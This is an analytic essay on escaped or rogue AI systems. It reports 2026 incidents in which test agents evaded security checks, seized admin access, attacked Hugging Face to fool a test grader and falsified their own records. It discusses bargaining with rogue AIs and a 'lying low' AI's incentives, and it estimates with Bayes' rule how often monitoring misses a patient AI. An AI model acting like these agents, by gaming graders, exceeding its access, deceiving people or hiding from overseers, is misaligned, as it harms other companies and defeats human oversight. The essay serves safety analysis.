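In an essay on when AIs would seek power, Carlsmith compares an AI's best way of going rogue with its best alternative. The choice depends on the chance of success, how much the AI wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, and how good the alternative is. An employee with an even chance of getting away with $10 million of her company's money may still not steal it because she likes her job, thinks theft is wrong or fears prison. People could make a takeover less attractive by offering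 the AI a better alternative, even if they could not change its goals.

The waiting model gives a rough idea of how good an offer would have to be to beat waiting. At L = 0.1, waiting gives the original AI a 34% chance of success, so an offer must be worth more than 34% of what victory is worth to it. If the AI doubts that people will keep their word, and would get nothing if they broke it, the offer must be better still.

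| Loss rate L (per month) | Offer needed if the AI fully trusts people | If it thinks there is a 50% chance they keep their word | If it thinks there is a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 34% | 67% | More than victory is worth |
| 0.25 | 11% | 23% | 57% |
| 0.45 | 5% | 10% | 26% |

Better detection and more trust both greatly reduce how much people would have to offer the AI to reach a settlement. At L = 0.1, an AI that thinks people will probably cheat is almost impossible to satisfy. The AI's goals also matter. An AI that wants a modest amount of computing power for a project might get nearly everything it wants from a deal, while one that wants to control the world's resources would get very little.

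### Legal rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving capable AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. In their opening game, people and AIs can each attack or leave the other alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would score higher if neither did.

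Current law pushes people and misaligned AIs towards conflict. A company owns its AI and may delete it at will, and Salib and Goldstein expect the company to do so if a replacement would serve its goals better. An AI that foresees this has reason to resist, and the state will take the company's side. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little deterrence, because it already expects people to shut it down.

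Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be shut down arbitrarily would not solve the problem either, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs grew stronger. Such a right would also help one side roughly as much as it hurt the other, so whether it brought peace would depend on the exact payoffs.

Trade can benefit both sides. For example, people might give an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cure for a cancer. If future trade were worth more than 2,000 points to each side in the game above, neither side would do better by attacking a peaceful partner. A side that expected an attack would still do better to attack as well, so trade would make peace possible but wouldn't guarantee it.

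Agreements between people and AIs would have to be small. No court could enforce a single treaty not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Courts can deal with a broken contract for computing power, and each side risks only a little on any one exchange. Over many exchanges, the relationship could become too valuable for either side to destroy.

The proposal fits AIs that are strong enough to be dangerous but not to be sure of winning. Salib and Goldstein accept that a much stronger AI might need nothing from people, but they argue that this point may be further off than it seems. Even an AI that was better at everything could gain by leaving some work to people and spending its own time on more valuable tasks. But if the AI keeps getting stronger, it may still use force once it can take more that way than it earns by trade. Property rights would also let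 it gain resources lawfully, which could speed up the shift in power.

These rights would do less for an AI that has already escaped and is hiding, because it would have to reveal itself to go to court. Its developer may also still run copies of the same model, and so have little need to buy the escaped AI's labor. The escaped AI can mostly offer its surrender and what it knows, such as how it got out and whether there are other copies. Under current law, however, it could not enforce anything a responder promised in return.

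### Whether either side could trust the other

An AI loses most of its bargaining power when it surrenders, and people could then delete it. People also could not be sure that it had surrendered every copy. An AI that had kept one in reserve would have good reason to claim it had surrendered them all.

When nobody can enforce a deal, making concessions in small steps can sometimes help the two sides avoid conflict. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over land that makes its owner stronger. They never fight if each small transfer changes the balance of power only slightly. War becomes possible when a single transfer, such as handing over a mountain pass, changes the balance a great deal. An escaped AI with several copies could in principle give them up one at a time and see how people responded. For an AI with one copy, revealing its location would be a single large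 concession, like handing over the mountain pass.

Reputation might help too. Fearon notes that it can make statements credible when similar situations keep recurring. A developer deals with many models, so breaking its word to one could make later models distrust it. This works only if they learn what happened and the developer expects to need their trust. A single escaped AI has no comparable reputation to protect, so people would have less reason to believe its promises than it would have to believe theirs.

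Generous terms could also encourage other AIs to escape, if escaping and then surrendering brought them more than staying. An offer therefore has to be better for the AI than hiding but worse than never having escaped. At L = 0.45, where hiding is worth about 5% as much to the AI as victory, a developer might be able to meet both conditions. At L = 0.1, the developer would have to give the AIs that stay more than a third of what they could gain by taking over.

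## What the AI incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Days earlier, OpenAI had found a smaller breach by agents in the same tests, repaired it and let the tests continue.

The models ran on OpenAI's own computers throughout, so this was not an escape in the sense that a stolen or self-copied model would be. The case is still relevant because OpenAI did not see what the agents were doing for eleven days, and its staff had already misjudged whether a local incident was over.

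### The first breach and its repair

The first signs came in May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. An agent in training needed a file it could not reach, and on May 12 it left a note on a shared internal service asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found the notes and began writing their own, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. By May 26 some agents had also reached the internet without permission.

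The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff noticed nothing for weeks. OpenAI says one team saw both the messages and the internet access in late May, about two weeks after the first note. The leaders who handled the later incident did not understand the importance of the messages, so the longer delay was inside the company.

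On June 26, agents taking a cybersecurity test gained administrator rights over the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using the service to exchange messages, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents continued for another week, until their traffic knocked out the service late on July 4.

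OpenAI opened an incident on July 5. Its responders found that agents had taken administrator control. The responders switched the service off the same day and revoked the agents' access. They then closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. OpenAI reported the weakness to the software's maker on July 6, and the tests resumed on July 7.

This fairly quick repair of a real weakness held for less than a day of testing. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later examined the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found unauthorized messages again by the afternoon of July 8, about twenty hours after the first of the new runs they examined had started.

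### From the break-in to OpenAI's admission

The agents also regained internet access on July 8. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories and some other internal data. They went from controlling one part of a server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The Institute for Security and Technology notes in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* that the company detected the intrusion largely with its own AI-based defenses and said that an autonomous agent had carried it out from start to finish.

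OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Agents were still breaking into other parts of OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about them on July 19, but at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly admitted its models' involvement on July 21, eight weeks after one of its teams first saw the warning signs.

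OpenAI had also received alerts on June 27 and July 5, and both times the responders' findings were correct but incomplete. On June 27 they understood that agents were communicating, but the test continued by default because nobody saw a need to stop it. In July they stopped the agents, but the people in charge did not know what the communication meant. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

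### Why the repair did not last

The repair removed the agents' access but not their reasons for seeking it. OpenAI ran the same models again on the same test, ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit software weaknesses. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these are probably impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack, 93% came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

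The model behind most of the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and it rarely gave up. OpenAI reviewed the training and found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings for shortcuts and had sometimes been rewarded for it. Part of the training took place while agents were using the first message board. Erasing that board removed the notes, but the model probably still tended to look for places to leave them.

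So no agent had to survive the cleanup for the problem to return. This adds a possibility to the three explanations of a quiet incident given at the start (the AI is gone, stranded or waiting). The AI may be gone, but the developer may bring the same behavior back by restarting the same system under the same conditions. A search for surviving copies would then correctly find none.

A project can also outlast every agent that worked on it, as long as later agents can find the material left behind. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found tools and keys from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. Wijk and colleagues also mention a later group of agents that rediscovered the message board after July 13 and adopted its conventions.

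The second cleanup was much more thorough. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On July 29 they found one more version, with little traffic, and shut that down too. That version may have been harmless, but the company took six more days to find it, even though it owned the machines and was searching hard.

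### The outside inquiry and its limits

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

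These counts seem fairly reliable. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to its sender. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

The investigators' account of what the agents were thinking is less certain, because nobody could read so much material in six days. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they could check only parts of it. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

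The transcripts were also not entirely reliable, because in about 7% of them agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests, though subtler ones would have been harder to spot.

OpenAI also limited the scope. The inquiry covered events only up to July 13, six days before OpenAI's own alert, so it left out the later break-ins on OpenAI's network. The investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not run the research model themselves, and OpenAI could redact private information. Wijk and colleagues took no payment. They write that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgment calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

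### Cheating on a test

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent had to retrieve a secret code from a program to prove that it had hacked the program. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents worked out how to produce the codes without hacking anything. But they had read the research paper about the test and believed that a grader would check how they had obtained each code. Much of what they did over the next few days was meant to fool that grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to find out how the grader worked.

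OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so they could have passed by submitting the codes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that this effort did not improve their scores.

Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, and label the reasons they gave for joining. An agent could have several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

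| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining credentials or shared infrastructure more generally | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to hack | 25 |
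| Helping other agents | 21 |

Survival is not on the list, and the agents' behavior makes it an unlikely motive. Many volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt or crash their own run, so that others could learn from the result. One agent with a very large remaining budget objected that it would be throwing away its chance, but other agents persuaded it to go ahead.

The case against power as a motive is weaker. Two-thirds of the agents in the table sought credentials or infrastructure in general, and OpenAI describes agents that dropped their own tasks to gather access that the group might find useful. They seem to have sought power as a means to a test score. That is less alarming than seeking it for its own sake, but an impossible exam was enough to cause it.

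Many of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to do so.

### Neither immediate expansion nor lying low

The attack looks at first like immediate expansion. More than 50 agents were using the main message board within hours of its creation, and hundreds switched to attacking Hugging Face on the day a way in appeared. The earlier group had been so active that it crashed the service it depended on.

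But the 1,200 agents were some of the tens of thousands that OpenAI's researchers had launched, not copies that an AI had made of itself. They had found one another. They also valued their new access mostly for what it might reveal about the grader. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the test, and it seems to have lost interest when others found no connection, whereas an AI trying to spread would still have wanted the servers.

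The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked the agents out. Early on July 12, many of them, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs. An AI trying to spread would have had reason to prepare for such a shutdown.

The agents were not lying low either. They were quiet between July 5 and July 8 because OpenAI had switched off the service and paused the tests. They often tried to get around automated security checks, and at least a fifth of them showed interest in falsifying their own records. But the target was nearly always the grader or another automated check. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents thought about hiding from people.

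Under the waiting rule, these agents had little reason to delay. Their goals apparently ended with the test, and many of their runs lasted a few days at most, so a stronger position next month was worth nothing to them. Within a run, their behavior roughly fits the rule, since agents with little budget left took the biggest risks and those with plenty were more reluctant. But this is weak support, because the coordinators deliberately recruited agents that were about to run out of budget.

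The agents showed some restraint. They often paused when another agent asked them to hold off. One considered keeping a method to itself, in case others used it and prompted a fix. Axelrod attributed the same reasoning to a government with a secret weapon. Another agent, after Hugging Face had cut it off, mistook the lockout for a temporary fault and decided to wait until the service recovered. None of this amounts to a plan to wait for a better moment to challenge people.

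The closest match is Carlsmith's example of a model that breaks out only to get its reward on the current task. Such a model probably stops when the task ends, but the risk returns with the next task.

### METR's assessment before and after July

A few months before the incident, METR's Frontier Risk Report found that agents at OpenAI and three other companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones. For that assessment, in February and March 2026, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI.

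METR's exercise had weaknesses of its own. Companies could drop out without the public learning of it, and could redact what they had shared. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that had little bearing on its conclusions. If these arrangements biased the result, they probably made it too mild.

The July events only partly fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI's staff had launched these agents and knew they were running. The staff didn't know, though, that the agents had organized themselves and were attacking another company. Still, a group of 1,200 agents cooperating for days is hard to call small, so the incident suggests that the possible scale had grown considerably since March.

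We can learn much less about robustness from the incident, because the agents hardly tried to survive a search. Hugging Face expelled them without knowing whose they were. OpenAI started investigating on July 19 and uncovered the connection in about a day. Yet the July 5 investigation had found the administrator breach but missed the significance of the messages. How long the agents lasted seems to have depended less on their skill than on whether investigators knew what to look for.

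It also depended on where OpenAI had switched on its monitoring. OpenAI already had systems that read its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved its monitors with this incident in mind, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well they would catch an unfamiliar kind of misconduct.

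METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company exercise in late 2026. Its reviews since July have been narrower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, and it relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That review covers AI speeding up AI research, so it does not show whether a rogue deployment would now be harder to remove.

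### Incidents at other developers

Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own within days of OpenAI's admission. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* reports that several versions of Anthropic's Claude model got out of a poorly sealed test environment and attacked the systems of three companies. Meta then disclosed that one of its models had attacked another company's systems during testing.

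*The Rise of Rogue AI Agents*, a blog post by Simonnet, a researcher at a security firm, says that neither company noticed the incidents at the time. They learned of them later through a review of 141,000 past test runs and a notice from a testing partner. If so, both companies went through a period in which they knew of no incidents even though some had occurred.

Other cases show more deception of people than Wijk and colleagues found. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to trick real people into adding malicious code to a public software project. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) discusses OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki in May to collaborate on their tasks, and at one point posed as its administrator. The public learned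 of this only in September, although OpenAI had apparently known for months.

Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person. His objection is fair here, since the agents in these incidents were mostly using unapproved means to do tasks people had set them. But the agents on the wiki imitated a human administrator, and nobody has explained why. Models of this generation may hide from people as well as from automatic graders.

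### Evidence about an AI that plans to wait

None of these cases involved an AI known to be biding its time. People found the agents because they crashed a service, set off alarms, broke into a company that was watching or left records that somebody later read. An AI that did very little would have been much less likely to be found, so it is unsurprising that no such case is known.

The transcripts provide some evidence against a hidden long-term plan in the models behind the July attack. If a model had such a plan and revealed it in one transcript in a thousand, there would be a 73% chance of at least one slip among 1,300 transcripts. If the AI analysts recognized only half the slips, the chance of finding one would be about 48%, or over 99% if the model slipped once in a hundred transcripts. This calculation treats the transcripts as independent, though, and nearly all came from one model.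 If that model never wrote its plan down, reading 1,300 transcripts would reveal no more about it than reading one. The investigators were also trying to explain the attack, so they may have missed a plan unrelated to it.

An AI that had really escaped might leave no such transcripts. OpenAI could reconstruct the attack because the agents' reasoning ran on its computers and it had kept the records. If a copy were running on someone else's machine, its developer would have only the records from before the escape.

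The incidents show that some of the abilities a patient AI would need already exist. The agent that started the main message board concluded that its task was impossible and later handed its notes to another agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. Agents kept a project going as individual runs ended, and found new routes after people closed the old ones. Nobody has seen a model combine these abilities with a goal that extends beyond its task.

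The incidents also fit Barak's prediction that people would see increasingly large failures before an AI could take over. OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot". But Barak's argument is reassuring only if people act on such warnings. The tests continued after a team saw the first warning in May and responders saw another in June.

OpenAI was lucky that its agents acted quickly, because this exposed the failure of its July 5 repairs within two weeks. If the agents had been able and inclined to wait, the tests would still have resumed on July 7, no alarms would have gone off, and by August the repairs would have appeared to work.

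## What a quiet period proves after a local incident

After an incident, each quiet week makes it somewhat more likely that the AI is gone. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the increase, which depends on what a surviving AI would have been doing and how easily people would have noticed it.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Suppose a company has deleted every copy of the AI it could find. Its staff think there is an 80% chance that the AI is gone, 10% that it survives and is spreading, and 10% that it survives and is lying low. Then 90 days pass without any sign of it. Leaving false alarms aside, the chance of seeing nothing is 100% if the AI is gone. The staff put it at 5% if the AI is spreading and 80% if it is lying low. All these numbers are illustrative.

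In 1,000 hypothetical incidents like this one, the AI is gone in 800, spreading in 100 and lying low in 100. All 800 incidents in which it is gone stay quiet, as do 5 of those in which it is spreading and 80 of those in which it is lying low. An AI therefore survives in 85 of the 885 quiet incidents. The quiet period lowers the chance of survival from 20% to 9.6%, and in 94% of the quiet incidents where an AI survives, it is lying low.

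Bayes' rule puts the same calculation into a formula. Write Pr(H) for the probability of a hypothesis H before the evidence E comes in, and Pr(H | E) for its probability afterwards. Then

Pr(H | E) = Pr(E | H) × Pr(H) / Pr(E)

The probability that an AI is lying low, given 90 quiet days, is then 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.885, or about 0.09, where 0.885 is the overall chance of 90 quiet days.

| What happened to the AI | Probability before | Chance of 90 quiet days | Probability after |
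|---|---|---|---|
| It is gone | 80% | 100% | 90.4% |
| It is spreading | 10% | 5% | 0.6% |
| It is lying low | 10% | 80% | 9.0% |

The quiet period nearly rules out expansion but hardly changes the chance that the AI is lying low.

The blog post *Absence of Evidence* uses unicorns to explain the difference. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative. People have explored most of the world's land, so if unicorns existed, somebody would have found one with perhaps 99% probability. Finding none is therefore 100 times as likely if unicorns don't exist as if they do. In the company's case, 90 quiet days are 20 times as likely if the AI is gone as if it is spreading, but only 1.25 times as likely as if it is lying low.

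The starting figure of 80% must come from evidence other than the quiet period, such as how thoroughly the staff cleaned up. A manager who became optimistic because nothing had happened for weeks, and then applied Bayes' rule to those weeks, would be counting the same evidence twice.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they were.

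| Assumption | Chance that the AI survives, after 90 quiet days |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 9.6% |
| A spreading AI has a 20% chance of staying unnoticed, not 5% | 11.1% |
| An AI lying low has a 99% chance of staying unnoticed, not 80% | 11.5% |
| An AI lying low has a 40% chance of staying unnoticed | 5.3% |
| An AI lying low has a 10% chance of staying unnoticed | 1.8% |
| The initial 20% is 19% spreading and 1% lying low | 2.1% |
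| The initial 20% is 1% spreading and 19% lying low | 16.0% |
| The initial chance of survival is 5%, split equally | 2.2% |
| The initial chance of survival is 50%, split equally | 29.8% |

The initial chance of survival matters a great deal. For a given initial chance, the most important factor is how the staff divide it between spreading at once and lying low. Two people could agree that the AI had a 20% chance of surviving the cleanup, but after the same 90 quiet days one could put that chance at 2% because they think this AI would have spread at once, while the other could put it at 16% because they think it would have waited.

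The staff's ability to notice a spreading AI matters least. Even if they were certain to notice one, the chance that the AI had survived would still be 9.1%. Companies may well put most of their effort into this kind of monitoring, since a spreading AI is the more urgent danger, but past a certain point, improving it does little more to help them judge whether the incident is over.

Detection power is the chance that monitoring would have shown a surviving AI during the period, if there was one. If s is the chance of survival beforehand and d is the detection power, the chance of survival after a quiet period is

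s(1 − d) / (1 − sd)

In the example, d is 95% against a spreading AI and 20% against one lying low. The average, 57.5%, gives the 9.6% found above. A team that had tested its monitoring only against spreading AIs might put 95% into the formula and get 1.2%, about an eighth of the right figure.

A longer quiet period is further evidence that the AI is gone only if the staff have a new chance of finding it. If an AI lying low had an independent 20% chance of being noticed in every 90 days, the chance that it survived would fall to 7.4% after 180 quiet days and to about 5% after a year. But the 20% might instead mean that the company watches one in five of the places where a copy could be. A copy anywhere else would go unnoticed in the second 90 days too, so the chance that one survived would stay at about 9% until the staff looked somewhere new.

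### When an AI chooses to be silent

In practice, the 10% for lying low has to cover both an AI that chooses to stay quiet and stranded copies that survive but are quiet only because they cannot grow.

Suppose 7 of those 10 percentage points are the chance of stranded copies and 3 are the chance of a patient AI, and each has an 80% chance of staying unnoticed. After 90 quiet days the figures are 6.3% and 2.7%, which is still 7 to 3. A year of quiet would lower both figures without changing the ratio, because we can't tell harmless stranded copies from a patient AI by watching them as long as they behave alike.

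If a stranded copy and a patient AI behave differently, a quiet period may even make the patient AI relatively more likely. A stranded copy doesn't adjust to the people looking for it, so an ordinary search may well find it. If, over 90 days, a stranded copy has a 60% chance of staying unnoticed and a patient AI has a 95% chance, the patient AI's share of the two cases rises from 30% to 40%. The probability of a stranded copy falls from 7% to 4.8%, while that of a patient AI rises slightly, from 3% to 3.3%. The search was still worthwhile because it made survival less likely overall, but it mostly removed cases other than the patient AI.

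A stranded copy that has done nothing for a year will probably do nothing next month, unless somebody moves it to a better machine. A patient AI's quiet year is much weaker evidence about next month, because the AI stays quiet only while waiting looks better than acting. It may also adapt to the company's response. If it knew that the company would relax after 90 quiet days, it would have a reason to stay quiet for at least that long.

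### How people measure detection power

Responders can estimate detection power by testing their monitoring on cases where they already know the answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with a monitor that looks for models cheating on the institute's tests. Its staff picked out examples of cheating by hand and checked how many the monitor missed. They still treat the monitor's count as a minimum, because it may miss other cases.

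This method is sensible, but it probably overstates the chance of catching a careful AI. It uses only examples that people managed to recognize, much as published discovery times for computer intrusions leave out the intruders nobody found. An AI trying to avoid recognition would be harder to catch than the average example.

Persistent and careless systems are much easier to notice. AISI describes a model given a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. A responder who estimated detection power from cases like this would be measuring how well the alarm catches systems that make little effort to avoid it.

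AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring says that many of the techniques are new and that how well they work is poorly understood. Monitoring may also be getting less effective at detection. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report for AISI, finds that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than expected.

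In the worked example, halving detection power against both kinds of AI would raise the chance of survival after 90 quiet days from 9.6% to 15%. A spreading AI would account for more than a third of that 15%. The quiet period would no longer come close to ruling out expansion, the only conclusion it had strongly supported. A company that relied on last year's test of its monitoring could miss this drop in detection power.

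### Evidence a waiting AI cannot withhold

Much monitoring looks for misconduct, such as a break-in or an attempt to deceive someone, and an AI that is lying low may commit none for months. But a stored copy still takes up storage space, and a running copy uses processing power and electricity. Searching for this resource use works equally well for finding an AI that is waiting and one that is stranded, because it doesn't depend on what the AI is trying to do.

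Such a search works best on machines that the searchers control and whose normal use they know. It is much weaker elsewhere. A company can check its own data centers but not every other company's, and a copy that runs only occasionally may use too little power to stand out.

The responders can also try to account for every copy and every form of access the AI had. They would list the places where copies ran, everything that left those places, each machine that could have received a copy, and all the accounts and permissions the AI could use, then check each item. If the list is complete and every item checks out, no copy is left to lie low, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the AI's later behavior.

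Suppose the company in the example makes such an account, and that it would have revealed a surviving copy 95% of the time, whether or not the ordinary monitoring noticed anything. If it reveals none, the chance that a copy survived falls from 9.6% to about 0.5%. If the account would have revealed a copy only half the time, the chance falls to 5%. The true figures would be somewhat higher if the AI could plan, because a surviving copy would then be more likely to be in the part that nobody can account for than it would be by chance. Records that the AI could have altered should not count towards the account.

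The AI's records from before the escape may show whether a surviving copy could be patient, but not whether a copy survived.

Even a perfect account of the existing copies doesn't rule out the behavior recurring if the developer restarts the same model, as Wijk and colleagues found at OpenAI in July 2026.

### Danaher's objection

If an AI's good behavior can always be a trick, it is hard to see what would show that the AI was safe. The legal scholar John Danaher made this objection to Bostrom's treacherous turn in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). He compares Bostrom's argument to a defense some religious philosophers give when others point to suffering in the world.

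The problem of evil, which sceptical theists are answering, starts from the idea that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. Some suffering, like that of a deer that burns in a forest fire with nobody there to see it, seems to serve no such good. Proponents conclude that it probably serves none, which is evidence against God's existence. Sceptical theists reject the inference from seeming pointless to being pointless. They argue that people know only a small part of all the goods there could be, so God may have reasons that people cannot grasp.

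Bostrom's critics also reason from how things seem. They would release an AI that had always behaved well in tests, and Bostrom answers them with the treacherous turn. Danaher points out that in both debates the defender blocks an ordinary inference by appealing to a mind far more intelligent than ours, which may be planning much further ahead.

Critics of sceptical theism argue that it undermines ordinary moral judgements. If you found a child in the woods, tied to a tree and bleeding to death, almost everyone would think it obvious that you should help. But if any suffering might serve some unknown good, a sceptical theist has no grounds for confidence that helping is better than walking on. Some theists dispute this, and Danaher takes no side. He asks whether accepting the possibility of a treacherous turn spreads doubt in the same way.

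He thinks it may, though only through people's beliefs about AI. An AI that can hide its intentions might also hide how intelligent it is, so a dangerous AI could already exist. In 2015, Danaher asked whether Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson, a program that had won a television quiz, might be "biding their time".

Two opposite conclusions could follow. One is that the idea is absurd and Bostrom should drop or revise it. People successfully rely on the past behavior of machines all the time. Danaher compares doubting this to the philosopher David Hume's argument that past sunrises cannot prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which has merit but which nobody follows in everyday life. On this view, AI could still be dangerous, and people would keep testing it cautiously.

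The other conclusion is that Bostrom is right to take such strange possibilities seriously, and that people should be even more worried than he is. They should stop all AI research and hope that no existing system has already crossed the line. The benefits of AI wouldn't be reassuring, since an AI that helps people now could still harm them later. Danaher doesn't choose between the two conclusions. He thinks the dispute depends on how likely a scenario has to be before anyone should act on it, and he suspects that people debating AI have set this standard absurdly low.

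More recently, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a similar complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objecting that Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not contain the evidence its title leads readers to expect. They have an interest in the matter, since they founded the AI company Mechanize and their critics tell them that its work will destroy the world, but this doesn't make the complaint wrong.

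The objection matters in practice after an escape. A responder who held that silence could never count as evidence of safety could learn nothing from monitoring that found nothing, and would have to keep paying for it.

### Weak evidence is still evidence

Good behavior is evidence of safety, but only up to a limit. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an AI is safe, a 5% chance that it is dangerous and clumsy, and a 5% chance that it is dangerous and able to imitate a safe AI perfectly. The clumsy AI passes any given test 90% of the time. If the AI passes 100 tests, the clumsy case is practically ruled out, and the chance that the AI is safe rises to 94.7%. Another thousand passes would not raise it further, because the safe AI and the perfect imitator both pass every time.

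This answers part of Danaher's objection. The treacherous turn limits what tests of behavior can show, but it doesn't make them worthless, and it doesn't affect other kinds of evidence. Evidence can still count against the belief that an escaped AI is lying low, for instance if responders account for every copy. The belief becomes untestable only if the people who hold it explain away every result.

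The limit on what a quiet period can prove depends on how likely the AI is to be a good imitator, and hence on its ability to plan. Watson could answer quiz questions but couldn't carry out a long deception, so its harmless record was fairly good evidence that it was harmless. Danaher's example is therefore less troubling than it looks. An AI that can plan for months and knows that people are watching could produce a spotless record on purpose. So 90 quiet days are strong evidence about a system like a computer worm, but only weak evidence about an AI that can plan this well.

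Danaher mentions a difference between God and AI that makes good behavior weaker evidence in the case of AI. Believers hold that God made the whole world, so everything in it gives some clue to what God intends. People see a superintelligent AI mainly in artificial tests, which reveal much less about its goals. Danaher takes this as a reason to prefer the more worried of his two conclusions.

The post *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives a personal estimate that illustrates how much weak evidence can matter. Its author would have put the chance of scheming in the first AIs that greatly speed up safety research at about 25% in 2022, and now puts it at about 15%, partly because expected traces of scheming are missing. By Bayes' rule, the reasons for this change are together about 1.9 times as likely if such AIs don't scheme as if they do. That makes them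 useful but far from decisive evidence, and the author still considers 15% high. The same reasons hardly change the author's view of AIs vastly more intelligent than people.

### Reading every silence as a threat

People can also make the opposite mistake of treating silence as a sign of danger. In February 1942, someone at a congressional hearing pointed out to Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage. Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". The lack of sabotage convinced him that a hidden network was timing its sabotage, as Japan had timed the attack on Pearl Harbor. The United States government later interned Japanese Americans.

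In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that a secret network might well hold back, but an absence of sabotage is still more likely if there is no network. The quiet should therefore have made Warren less convinced that one existed.

One commenter under the essay defends part of Warren's reasoning by separating three possibilities: no saboteurs, a few disorganized ones, or a disciplined network waiting for orders. The commenter argues that an absence of sabotage counts against disorganized saboteurs more than against a disciplined network. This is correct and compatible with Yudkowsky's point. In the worked example, the share of surviving AIs that are lying low rises from 50% to 94%, while the chance that any AI is lying low falls from 10% to 9%.

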